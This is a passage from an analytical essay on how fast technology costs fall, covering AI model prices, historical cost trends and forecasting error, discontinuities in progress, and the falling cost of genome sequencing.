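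The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual knowledge in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the density law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was about 1.6 points a year, which was not distinguishable from zero. The paper's explanation is that developers have learned to fit reasoning and language skills into fewer parameters, but facts still need about as many as before.

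A small model that matches an older, larger one on reasoning questions may know far fewer facts, so its lower price partly reflects a narrower product. This weakens the comparison with genome sequencing. The 12x rise in density also can't be multiplied by the fall in prices, because those prices already reflect the savings from running smaller models.

### The rising cost of the best models

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as older capabilities get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

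The price of a fixed score can fall while the cost of frontier performance rises. If the first falls 7x a year and the second rises 5x, a user satisfied with last year's results pays a seventh as much, while one who always wants the best pays five times as much.

Some progress in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when *The Price of Progress* held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference for competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified, possibly because developers improved those skills through post-training that did not directly raise the cost of each answer.

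Higher costs per task do not necessarily make AI less economical. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord on the cost of scaling AI, Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps and longer outputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as human labour on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. Half of the attempts at that horizon fail, however, so users also have to find the failures and redo the work. The estimate is a good answer to the claim that frontier models are becoming unaffordable, but it doesn't show that the price of running them is falling.

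### Whether the price falls can last

A company that sells a model at five times its cost can cut the price 5x by giving up its profit, but only once. That cut looks like a rate of 5x a year in a single year's data, but adds only 1.4x a year over five years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a similar price drop follows each new capability, because the first companies to offer it can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

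Subsidies have the same effect. Zhu notes that list prices may be far from costs where companies subsidise them, and that discounts for large customers are mostly secret. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's essay, suggested adding AI companies' losses to their prices, and expected this to make the curve much flatter. Losses could distort a year or two of data, but they are unlikely to explain the whole decline. Prices falling 13x a year would fall about 2,200x in three years. If they had started at cost and costs had not changed, sellers would now be recovering less than a tenth of a cent for every dollar they spent.

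Long price records for open-weight models are the most useful for judging whether technical progress is continuing, because sellers of these models have less profit to give up, so price cuts are more likely to reflect lower costs. Even these records measure only how quickly existing capabilities become cheaper. If developers stopped reaching new capabilities, prices could keep falling for years as smaller models caught up with the last frontier model.

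A pause in price falls is just as hard to interpret. Zhu's main index did not fall between January and July 2026, after falling by more than half over the previous eleven months. Slower technical progress could explain the pause, but so could strong demand, higher margins or a lack of new low-cost models. Half of the index's total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, so the pause may be a gap between such releases.

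## Improvement rates across many technologies

Records of AI prices cover only a few years, but records for other technologies, some of them several decades long, show how fast costs usually fall and how often a fast trend continues.

### Measured rates

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from milk and beer to solar panels and computer memory. Most of the data came from a Santa Fe Institute database, whose compilers took whatever series they could find. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

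Two numbers describe how each technology's cost changes. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so a technology with μ = −0.10 typically falls in cost by a factor of e^0.10 ≈ 1.11 a year. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of those yearly changes.

| Technology | Years of data | μ | Yearly factor | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 2.32x | 0.83 |
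| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 1.79x | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 1.65x | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 1.57x | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | 1.43x | 0.29 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −0.12 | 1.13x | 0.10 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 1.11x | 0.15 |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | −0.04 | 1.04x | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 1.02x | 0.02 |

The five fastest technologies are well ahead of the rest. Polyester fibre, in sixth place, improved only 1.13x a year, and the median technology improved about 1.07x. Chemicals and metals make up roughly three quarters of the 53 technologies, so the median reflects heavy industry more than technology in general. The series also omit most changes in quality, so they understate progress in products such as televisions.

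Slow improvement adds up if it lasts. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That is a 2,330-fold fall over 57 years, but an average improvement of only 1.15x a year.

Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues measured performance rather than cost in about 30 "technological domains", each a set of devices that do one job using one body of knowledge. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives improvement rates of 3% to 65% a year. These rates are slopes of the natural logarithm of performance, so they mean performance grew by a factor of 1.03x to 1.92x a year.

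Basnet and Magee also propose a model to explain why progress is exponential and why its speed varies so much. Inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which then become material for further combinations, so the stock of ideas grows in proportion to its size. A domain is slower to use those ideas when its components interact strongly. In machines that carry power, changing one part often causes problems elsewhere, such as waste heat, while designers can divide an information-processing chip into more independent parts. The rate of improvement in the model also depends on how strongly performance responds when designers change a basic dimension such as size.

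### Estimates from patents

The domains with measured improvement rates cover less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate rates for the rest. They used the overlaps between two official patent classification systems to define 1,757 domains, which contain 97% of a set of 5.1 million patents from 1976 to 2015.

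To estimate a domain's rate of improvement, they calculated how central its patents are in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the citation paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. They then fitted a line relating average centrality, X, to the logarithm of the improvement rate in the 30 measured domains, which gives:

estimated rate = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × e^(σ²/2)

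The last term corrects for the bias introduced by converting an average of logarithms back to ordinary numbers. The same group had earlier found a correlation of 0.8 between a similar measure of centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate.

The mean estimated rate is 19% a year. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5% a year (a factor of 1.44). Computing and communications account for 106 of these, though they make up only a tenth of all domains. The slowest domains include candles, handles, hammocks and devices for removing hair.

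The 20 fastest domains all involve software. Network management for client-server applications improves fastest, at 228.8% a year. If that rate is an exponent, as in the underlying equation, performance grows almost 10x a year and would grow by a factor of about 10^20 in two decades.

That figure is only a rough guide, because the fastest measured domain improved by 65% a year and the estimates at the top of the list extrapolate far beyond the data behind the formula. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured long-run performance in software. Estimates for broad domains can also obscure fast-improving technologies. For example, enzymatic methods for synthesising, detecting and amplifying biological molecules, a field close to DNA sequencing, have an estimated rate of only 5.6%. The estimates are good evidence that most technologies improve slowly and that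 the fastest are mostly information technologies, but weak evidence of how fast the fastest ones improve.

The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. If patents are a fair measure of research effort, fields with more effort do not improve much faster than fields with less. This comparison between fields does not show what would happen if one field increased its effort.

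### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond assume that costs fall at a steady exponential rate, whatever that rate is. This generalises Moore's law to other technologies:

cost = C₀ × e^(−kt)

Here *t* is time and *k* is the rate of decline. Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft production, instead relates cost to Z, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

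cost = C₁ × Z^(−b)

Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −*b*, so each doubling of cumulative production reduces cost by the same percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that *b* is 0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling therefore multiplies their cost by 2^(−0.38) = 0.77, a fall of 23%.

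The two laws are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If Z = Z₀ × e^(rt), then:

cost = C₁ × (Z₀ × e^(rt))^(−b) = (C₁ × Z₀^(−b)) × e^(−brt)

This is Moore's law with *k* = *br*. For solar modules, *b* is 0.38 and *r* is 0.318, so Wright's law predicts that prices fall at a rate of 0.38 × 0.318 = 0.121 a year. The rate measured directly from prices is also 0.121.

Cumulative production usually stays close to an exponential curve because a running total smooths out yearly fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws' forecasts for 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have.

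Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose solar manufacturers keep yearly output constant from now on. After a long period of growth at *r* = 0.318, cumulative production equals about 1/0.318 = 3.1 years of current output. Ten years later it equals 13.1 years of output, or 4.2 times as much. Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by 42% over those ten years, with the yearly fall shrinking from 10% to 3%. Moore's law predicts that they will fall by 70%, or 11% every year.

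Which forecast to trust depends on whether production causes costs to fall. Manufacturers may learn by making things, but lower prices also increase sales, so production and cost would be correlated either way. The Second World War helps separate these explanations because governments expanded military production abruptly. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lafond and others, which found that experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in military products' costs. They also cite a finding that performance kept improving exponentially in domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, which is evidence against a simple link between effort and progress.

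*The structure of technological learning* (2026) criticises Wright's law for using deployment as a stand-in for all the mechanisms that reduce costs, when different components may become cheaper for different reasons. Forecasters must also decide whose production to count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares three versions of Wright's law with Moore's law and prefers a version in which costs depend on cumulative deployment worldwide.

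The difference between the laws could matter for AI chips if spending slows. Under Moore's law, price-performance would keep improving at the same rate. But if Wright's law is even partly causal, slower growth in chip production would also slow the improvement in price-performance, so two terms of the growth identity would fall together.

### The width of a forecast

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

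y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, because an unusually bad year raises the starting point for every later year. To forecast cost τ years ahead, an analyst averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate μ and extends the trend from the latest value. If K is known, the expected squared error of the forecast is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. When K must also be estimated from the data, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The errors then follow a Student t distribution, which makes large misses more likely than a normal distribution does.

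Farmer and Lafond tested the method by placing themselves at many points in the past and using only the preceding six years of data. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. They could explain the excess by assuming that unusually fast or slow years tend to come in succession. This adds a parameter, θ, and replaces the bracket in the formula with:

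[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well.

Consider a technology with ten years of data whose cost has fallen 1.5x a year. Ten yearly figures give nine yearly changes, so *m* = 9. For a forecast five years ahead, the original bracket is 5 + 25/9 = 7.8, and the version with θ = 0.63 is 13.1. Continuing the trend would make the technology 1.5^5 = 7.6x cheaper. The 95% interval around that figure depends on the assumed volatility:

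| Assumed K | Interval with independent shocks | Interval with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, an unusually steady technology | 4.0–14x | 3.3–17x |
| 0.24, as for transistors | 1.6–36x | 1.0–56x |
| 0.33, typical at this speed | 0.9–63x | 0.5–120x |

The volatility in the last row comes from a line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across the 53 technologies, K = 0.02 − 0.76μ. With θ = 0.63, the technology could plausibly end up twice as expensive or 120 times cheaper. The formula with θ is only approximate for such a short series, but the forecast is clearly very uncertain. More past data would only partly reduce this uncertainty. If shocks are independent, about 64% of the expected squared error comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the analyst knew the trend exactly.

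With intervals this wide, an acceleration can go undetected even after five years. If the yearly factor rose from 1.5x to 2x and stayed there, the total gain over five years would be 32x. If progress were as volatile as it has been for transistors, a constant underlying rate could produce a gain this large by chance.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily, and the fitted line explains 87% of the variation in volatility (K). Farmer and Lafond do not know why, though they suggest that technologies offering higher returns may also carry more risk.

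### Abrupt jumps

Sudden leaps are unlikely in a random walk with small yearly shocks. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for such leaps to judge whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a leap by how many years early it arrived compared with the previous trend. For example, if a measure has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a leap of 95 years.

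The researchers gathered suggestions from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom they offered a bounty. They then chose measures for which they could find historical data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
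| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
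| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Maximum working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. (Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in the introduction, but the statistics use 38.) AI Impacts treats 32% as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Deciding whether a jump was clear also required judgement, especially where the earlier data were sparse.

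Some of the jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aircraft got faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their first crossing broke the ships' speed record by a wide margin. Someone tracking aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump.

Trends in individual product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. Nuclear weapons, for example, released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but the researchers found no clear evidence that they produced explosions more cheaply. The list of jumps is therefore a poor guide to unit costs. The two AI trends in the investigation, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, contained no jump of more than ten years.

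Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to acceleration than single leaps. At a quick count, Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The maximum temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Growth in the record for light intensity went from about half a percent a year to an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mainly because of lasers. A new kind of technology can therefore raise the rate of progress for decades.

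Fast periods can also end abruptly. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. British warships grew at an accelerating rate until the 1860s, on a curve that, if extended, would soon have reached infinite size. The data stop there, but Grace has the impression that warships grew little for some time afterwards, and apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for 40 years.

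### How often fast trends persist

Farmer and Lafond's tests provide the best general evidence that trends persist. Their forecast errors shrank as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes that they tested in detail. If rates of improvement changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, but few technologies had enough data to test this.

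Individual products and components often follow an S-shaped curve, improving quickly and then levelling off. Singh and colleagues argue that a technology's long-run trend can still remain exponential, because it follows the best version available at each date and new designs replace old ones. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over very long spans found faster-than-exponential improvement, meaning the percentage rate itself rose, so a constant rate may be a good approximation only for periods of about 50 years or less.

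There is much less evidence on very fast trends. Only four of the 53 technologies improved by more than 1.5x a year. Transistors and computer memory averaged this rate for almost four decades, which shows that a fast trend can last. But both belong to the same industry, so they hardly count as separate cases, and the DNA sequencing data cover only 13 years. Four examples are too few to estimate what proportion of fast trends continue for another ten years.

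The way these technologies were selected makes past progress look more predictable than it was. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have a "strong sample bias", because the series come from published examples of falling costs. Farmer and Lafond also chose their 53 technologies by looking at each complete record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, and left out those that did not improve overall. One technology they left out is nuclear power, whose US costs experts underestimated by a factor of about three for several decades.

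## The falling cost of genome sequencing

DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, but its rate of improvement varied greatly from year to year.

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units, called bases, in a strand of DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) collected regular cost reports from the sequencing centres it funded. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* gives the full series of costs, in which the cost per human genome falls from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022.

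### Three phases

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Total fall | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 13x | 1.5x |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 923x | 5.5x |
| October 2011 – May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 15x | 1.3x |
| Whole series | $95.3 million | $525 | 181,000x | 1.8x |

The middle phase lasted four of the nearly 21 years but accounted for 56% of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. The cost fell fastest in the first year of that phase, when it dropped 21-fold, more than in all of either other phase. It fell 4.9-fold, 2.4-fold and 3.8-fold respectively in the next three years.

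Progress after 2011 was slow and irregular. Between April and October 2012 the cost rose from $5,901 to $6,618. Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* reported this as the first increase on record. In a single quarter of 2015 the cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363. On a logarithmic scale, that drop accounts for 42% of the whole decline since 2011. The cost then made no progress for three years, and was $1,245 in October 2015 and $1,392 in November 2018.

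The end of the series is less reliable than the rest. The last two entries are identical and, judging by the centres' output figures, each is based on only about 23 genomes' worth of sequence, compared with about 18,000 in the quarter to November 2019. Ending the series at November 2020 would raise the last phase's yearly factor only slightly, from 1.29x to 1.35x.

### What the figure counts

NHGRI counts the costs of routine production: labour, chemicals, administration, overheads, initial data processing and machines, whose purchase price is spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of new technology, computing equipment and most data analysis, including finding and interpreting a person's genetic variants.

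The result is an estimate for a standard product. For most of the period, the centres were not sequencing whole human genomes in bulk, and human projects made up most of their output only from 2009. The institute instead took the average cost of a megabase (a million bases) of raw sequence from any organism and multiplied it up:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 megabases × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times a laboratory reads each base. Repeated readings correct errors and help fit the fragments together, and short fragments need more readings. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the calculation used 6x coverage until October 2007, 10x in January 2008 and 30x from April 2008. In October 2007, for example, a megabase cost $397.09, so 3,000 megabases at 6x coverage cost the $7.15 million shown in the table.

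During the burst, the cost of raw sequence fell even faster than the cost per genome, because the change in coverage meant that each genome in 2011 required five times as much raw sequence as in 2007. The cost of raw sequence fell about 4,600-fold in those four years, or 8.2x a year, including a 104-fold fall in the first twelve months. The cost per genome is still the better measure, because a base in a short fragment is less useful than one in a long fragment.

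Part of the sudden fall in 2008 may be due to how the costs were recorded. The new machines arrived in about 2006 and 2007, and the centres tested them before using them for production. But the series includes only the older technology until October 2007 and only the newer from January 2008. If it had blended the two as laboratories switched, the fall would probably look more gradual.

The estimated cost for a given quarter can also differ from the cost of a real project. The dog genome, which is similar in size to the human genome, had cost about $30 million by its publication in 2005. The estimate for a human-sized genome at that time was $13.8 million. Projects took years, so laboratories did much of the work at earlier, higher prices.

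Popular accounts often start from the $2.7 billion cost of the Human Genome Project, which produced the first human sequence. This exaggerates the fall, because that total also paid for genetic maps, new technology and the genomes of other species. The project's first working draft cost about $300 million. The Our World in Data (2025) series is in current dollars, which slightly understates the fall. Adjusting for general inflation of 2–3% a year would raise the average rate from 1.80x to about 1.84x.

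### How the methods changed

Until October 2007 the centres in the series used Sanger sequencing. A laboratory copies a piece of DNA many times, adding tagged bases that stop the copying at random points. The copies pass through a capillary, a thin tube that sorts them by length, and a detector reads the tag at the end of each. This gives accurate reads of 500 to 600 bases, but each capillary can handle only one piece of DNA at a time. Costs fell 1.5x a year in this period as centres prepared samples better, used smaller amounts of chemicals and worked at larger scale.

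The second-generation machines read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. In sequencing by synthesis, the version that came to dominate, a laboratory fixes short fragments to a glass surface called a flow cell. The machine attaches a colour-coded base to each fragment, and a laser and camera record the colours, as Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) describes. It then repeats this for the next base. All the fragments share the same chemicals, camera and technician, so the cost per base falls as manufacturers fit more fragments on the surface. Longer runs also lower the cost per base, because each extra cycle reads one more base of every fragment. The centres' reports list runs of 35 to 100 cycles.

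These fragments, at first much shorter than Sanger reads, are hard to assemble from scratch. The Human Genome Project had already solved most of that problem by producing a reference genome. Laboratories could match each new fragment to its place in the reference, much as the picture on the box makes a jigsaw puzzle faster to do. Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore say the $1,000 genome is really a $1,000 alignment. The series doesn't include the cost of the reference genome that made these later genomes cheap.

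The drop in 2015 came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that used largely the same chemistry as before but ran far more reactions in parallel. The drop was large, but only about a seventh the size of the fall in the first year of the burst.

Economies of scale helped throughout. NHGRI funded twelve sequencing centres in 2000 and three from 2008 to 2015, which let each centre keep its expensive machines busy. Increased funding did not cause the burst, since the three centres' combined budget fell from $123 million in 2008 to $110 million in 2011.

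The output of these centres allows a rough test of Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. By Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures, the cost per genome fell by about 40% with each doubling of the centres' cumulative output, both before October 2007 and after October 2011. During the burst, each doubling brought a fall of about 50%, or 58% for raw sequence. The burst looks much less exceptional on this measure, because output also grew 870-fold. But the centres had roughly fixed budgets, so cheaper sequencing almost automatically meant more output. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that producing more DNA sequence made it cheaper.

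### Why the burst ended

One explanation is that the technical gains ran out. Laboratories could switch only once from reading one fragment per capillary to reading millions on a surface. After that, manufacturers had to improve the new method gradually, by packing fragments more densely, lengthening reads and building larger machines. The timing fits this explanation, because most of the gain came in the first two years, while several manufacturers were still competing to supply the centres.

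The other explanation is market power. Rob Carlson, an analyst and investor who has tracked the price of reading and writing DNA since 2000, argued on his blog synthesis (2014) that prices had stopped falling steeply mainly because Illumina had no serious competitor. Its machines produced so much of the world's sequence that the company could in effect set prices, and it had little reason to cut them. The centres' reports support his description of the market, since Illumina's machines quickly dominated their output and NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two rival systems from the start of 2013.

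Illumina's profit margin gives a rough limit on how much this could matter directly. According to *Guggenheim maintains Illumina stock Buy rating following Roche's AXELIOS pricing* (2025), the company had a gross margin of 68%, so selling at the cost of production would cut its prices by a factor of about 3.1. During the burst, costs fell that much every eight months. If the burst had continued for another four years, a genome would have cost about $8 in October 2015 instead of $1,245, a 148-fold difference. The margin may not have been 68% in 2015, but even a much higher one could not account for that difference.

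Market power can also slow progress indirectly, by reducing the pressure to develop better machines or to release them. This better explains the three years after 2015, when Illumina replaced the HiSeq X with its NovaSeq series but the cost per genome did not fall. Events in 2022 also support Carlson. Ultima Genomics, a new company, announced a $100 genome when the usual price was around $600, and Illumina soon announced machines that could sequence one for $200. Most likely, the burst ended because the switch to a new method was complete, and weak competition then kept progress slower than the technology allowed.

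The price of writing DNA fell far more slowly than the price of reading it. Carlson (2022) lists the price of short strands made by the standard method at $0.15 per base in 2003 and $0.06 in 2014, a 2.5-fold fall. Over the same years, NHGRI's cost of reading a genome fell about 7,000-fold. Manufacturers of DNA were still using the same basic chemistry, and Carlson saw no replacement close to market. The price of longer synthetic genes fell more, from $4 to $0.15 per base, or about 27-fold. Carlson (2018), in *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA*, credits the gains in sequencing to competition between technologies as well as between companies. New methods and competition are linked, because a rival usually needs a different method to challenge an established manufacturer.

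### Prices in 2025 and 2026

NHGRI's published series stops in 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace it, because laboratories now buy different kinds of genome data from many suppliers. Carlson still updates his own curves, and his latest sequencing figures, published on synthesis (2025), are based on Ultima's UG 100. This machine can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at 30x coverage and needs only about an hour of human work to start a run.

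Several companies now advertise genomes at or below $150:

| Supplier and product | Advertised or estimated price per genome |
|---|---|
| Ultima, UG 100 and UG200 with Solaris 2.0 Max | $60 |
| Element Biosciences, VITARI | $100 |
| Complete Genomics, CoolMPS 600 | $100 |
| Roche, Axelios 1 | $150 |
| Illumina, newest flow cell | perhaps $150 |

The $60 figure comes from an October announcement by Ultima Genomics (2026), and the others come from a March blog post, Omics! Omics!'s *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026). The lowest advertised price has fallen about 1.7x a year since early 2022, when it was roughly $600. That is faster than the 1.3x a year of the decade after 2011, but most of the fall came all at once, with Ultima's first announcement. The decline from Ultima's $100 price to its $60 price was only about 1.1x a year.

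These prices depend on conditions that many laboratories can't meet. Roche charges $2,400 per run and assumes 16 genomes per run, which gives $150 per genome. It also assumes that the laboratory uses each sensor chip 20 times, and it has not said what a sensor costs. Omics! Omics! cites a calculation that the same run might produce genomes for about $30 each if the laboratory read only one strand of the DNA instead of both, but nobody had yet independently compared the overall error rates of the two products. Roche launched the machine in June (Roche, 2026), so laboratories have little experience of what it costs to use.

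The machines are expensive. Ultima Genomics (2026) lists the UG200 Ultra at $1.25 million and says it can sequence 60,000 genomes a year. If that price is spread over three years, as in NHGRI's accounts, a laboratory that runs the machine at full capacity pays about $7 per genome for the machine. A laboratory that uses a tenth of the capacity pays about $69, which is more than the advertised price of the sequencing.

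Low prices from new suppliers may also take years to reach customers. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024) puts Illumina's market share at roughly 80%. J.P. Morgan analysts cited by MedTech Dive say laboratories moving to Illumina's newest machines are in no hurry to change supplier.

Producing a medical result from a genome costs far more than sequencing it. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to May 2024 that added up the cost of each step, including interpretation. The totals ranged from £2,114 to £4,423 per genome in 2024 prices. Many of these studies used older machines, which explains some of the gap between their totals and current list prices.

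A newer German study, *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026), estimated the cost of each step in sequencing a tumour at 100x coverage, healthy tissue at 30x, and the tumour's RNA. With allowances for staff absences, backup equipment and failed runs, each case cost €7,611 in a laboratory handling 300 cases a year and €3,860 in one handling 2,000. The flow cell accounted for €2,060 in both laboratories, so if it were free, the total would fall by 27% in the smaller one and 53% in the larger. As sequencing gets cheaper, the other steps make up more of the bill, and further cuts in the price of sequencing save the patient or insurer a smaller share of the total.

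List prices are thus a reasonable guide to the best available technology, but dividing NHGRI's $525 by Ultima's $60 would not give a rate of progress. NHGRI's figure includes labour, machines and overheads at working laboratories, while Ultima's is a supplier's price under favourable conditions. Carlson pointed out in 2014 that the difference between cost and price hardly mattered when costs fell tenfold in a year, but could be larger than a year's improvement once progress slowed.

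### The comparison with Moore's law

NHGRI's graph includes a line showing how costs would fall if they halved every two years, in keeping with Moore's law. The comparison made the graph famous. In *More than Moore's Mores*, the historian Joseph November (2018) calls it a comparison of "two almost wholly different phenomena" and argues that it helped persuade the American public to keep funding genomics while medical benefits were slow to arrive.

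He also objects that the two trends are not independent, since faster computers helped make sequencing cheaper. Chip companies kept to Moore's law through decades of planning, with shared roadmaps that set out what engineers had to achieve and when, so it is not a natural speed limit that another technology can beat. November cites another historian, Hallam Stevens, on the role of market forces, which the institute's account of falling costs barely mentions. Carlson similarly sees nothing in his curves that requires prices to keep falling.

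These criticisms concern what the comparison means, not whether costs fell. A simpler, statistical problem is that sequencing costs fell more slowly than the Moore's law line after 2011, by 1.3x a year against 1.4x, but the graph makes this hard to see. Costs stayed far below the line because sequencing had already built up a large lead in four years. A genome cost 384 times less than the line implied in October 2011, and 149 times less in May 2022.

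### Extrapolating from each phase

Forecasters who extended the current trend would have made large errors in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Rate extended | Forecast date | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 1.53x, from 2001–2007 | October 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,743 |
| October 2011 | 5.5x, from 2007–2011 | May 2022 | $0.0001 | $525 |
| October 2011 | 1.53x, from 2001–2007 | May 2022 | $86 | $525 |

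The third forecaster correctly expects the burst to end and the earlier rate to return, but is still too optimistic by a factor of six. A new method can make a technology improve several times faster for a few years, after which progress can become slower than it was before the change. Even after the slowdown, sequencing a genome in May 2022 cost 27 times less than it would have if the 2001 to 2007 trend had continued.

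## AI's rates beside the fastest historical cases

### Phones, solar panels and sequence data

In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing, Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute, which it then estimated at 4x a year, with the peak growth of three other technologies. Mobile phone adoption grew 2x a year from 1980 to 1987, installation of solar capacity 1.5x a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing 3.3x a year from 2008 to 2015.

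Epoch AI did not define these figures in its text or notes. The phone and solar figures are amounts, presumably phones in use and generating capacity. The sequencing figure doesn't match the well-known fall in sequencing cost, though it appears to describe it. In NHGRI's series, as given in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, the cost per genome fell from $3,063,820 in January 2008 to $3,970 in January 2015, or by a factor of 2.6 a year.

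The figure does match an estimate of volume. Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, estimated that the total amount of sequence data produced had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade, which is growth of 3.3x a year. If Epoch AI used this estimate or a similar one, all four of its figures describe amounts and the comparison is consistent, but it shows how fast people expanded their use of each technology rather than how fast the technology got cheaper.

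The amount bought can grow at a very different rate from the fall in unit cost, because its growth equals growth in spending multiplied by the fall in unit cost. If the volume of sequencing grew 3.3x a year while its unit cost fell 2.6x a year, spending grew by only about 1.3x a year, and cheaper sequencing accounted for 80% of the expansion on a logarithmic scale. In AI, by contrast, cheaper computing accounts for about 22% of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The split for sequencing is rough, since the volume estimate covers laboratories worldwide and the costs come from centres funded by one institute.

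The table compares AI's expansions with the historical cases. Each total, except the one for language models, is the yearly factor compounded over the whole period.

| Amount | Period | Yearly factor | Years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, all AI | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 14 | over 10 billion x |
| Frontier training compute, language models | since 2020 | 5x | about 6 | about 10,000x |
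| DNA sequence produced | about 2005–2015 | 3.3x | 10 | 145,000x |
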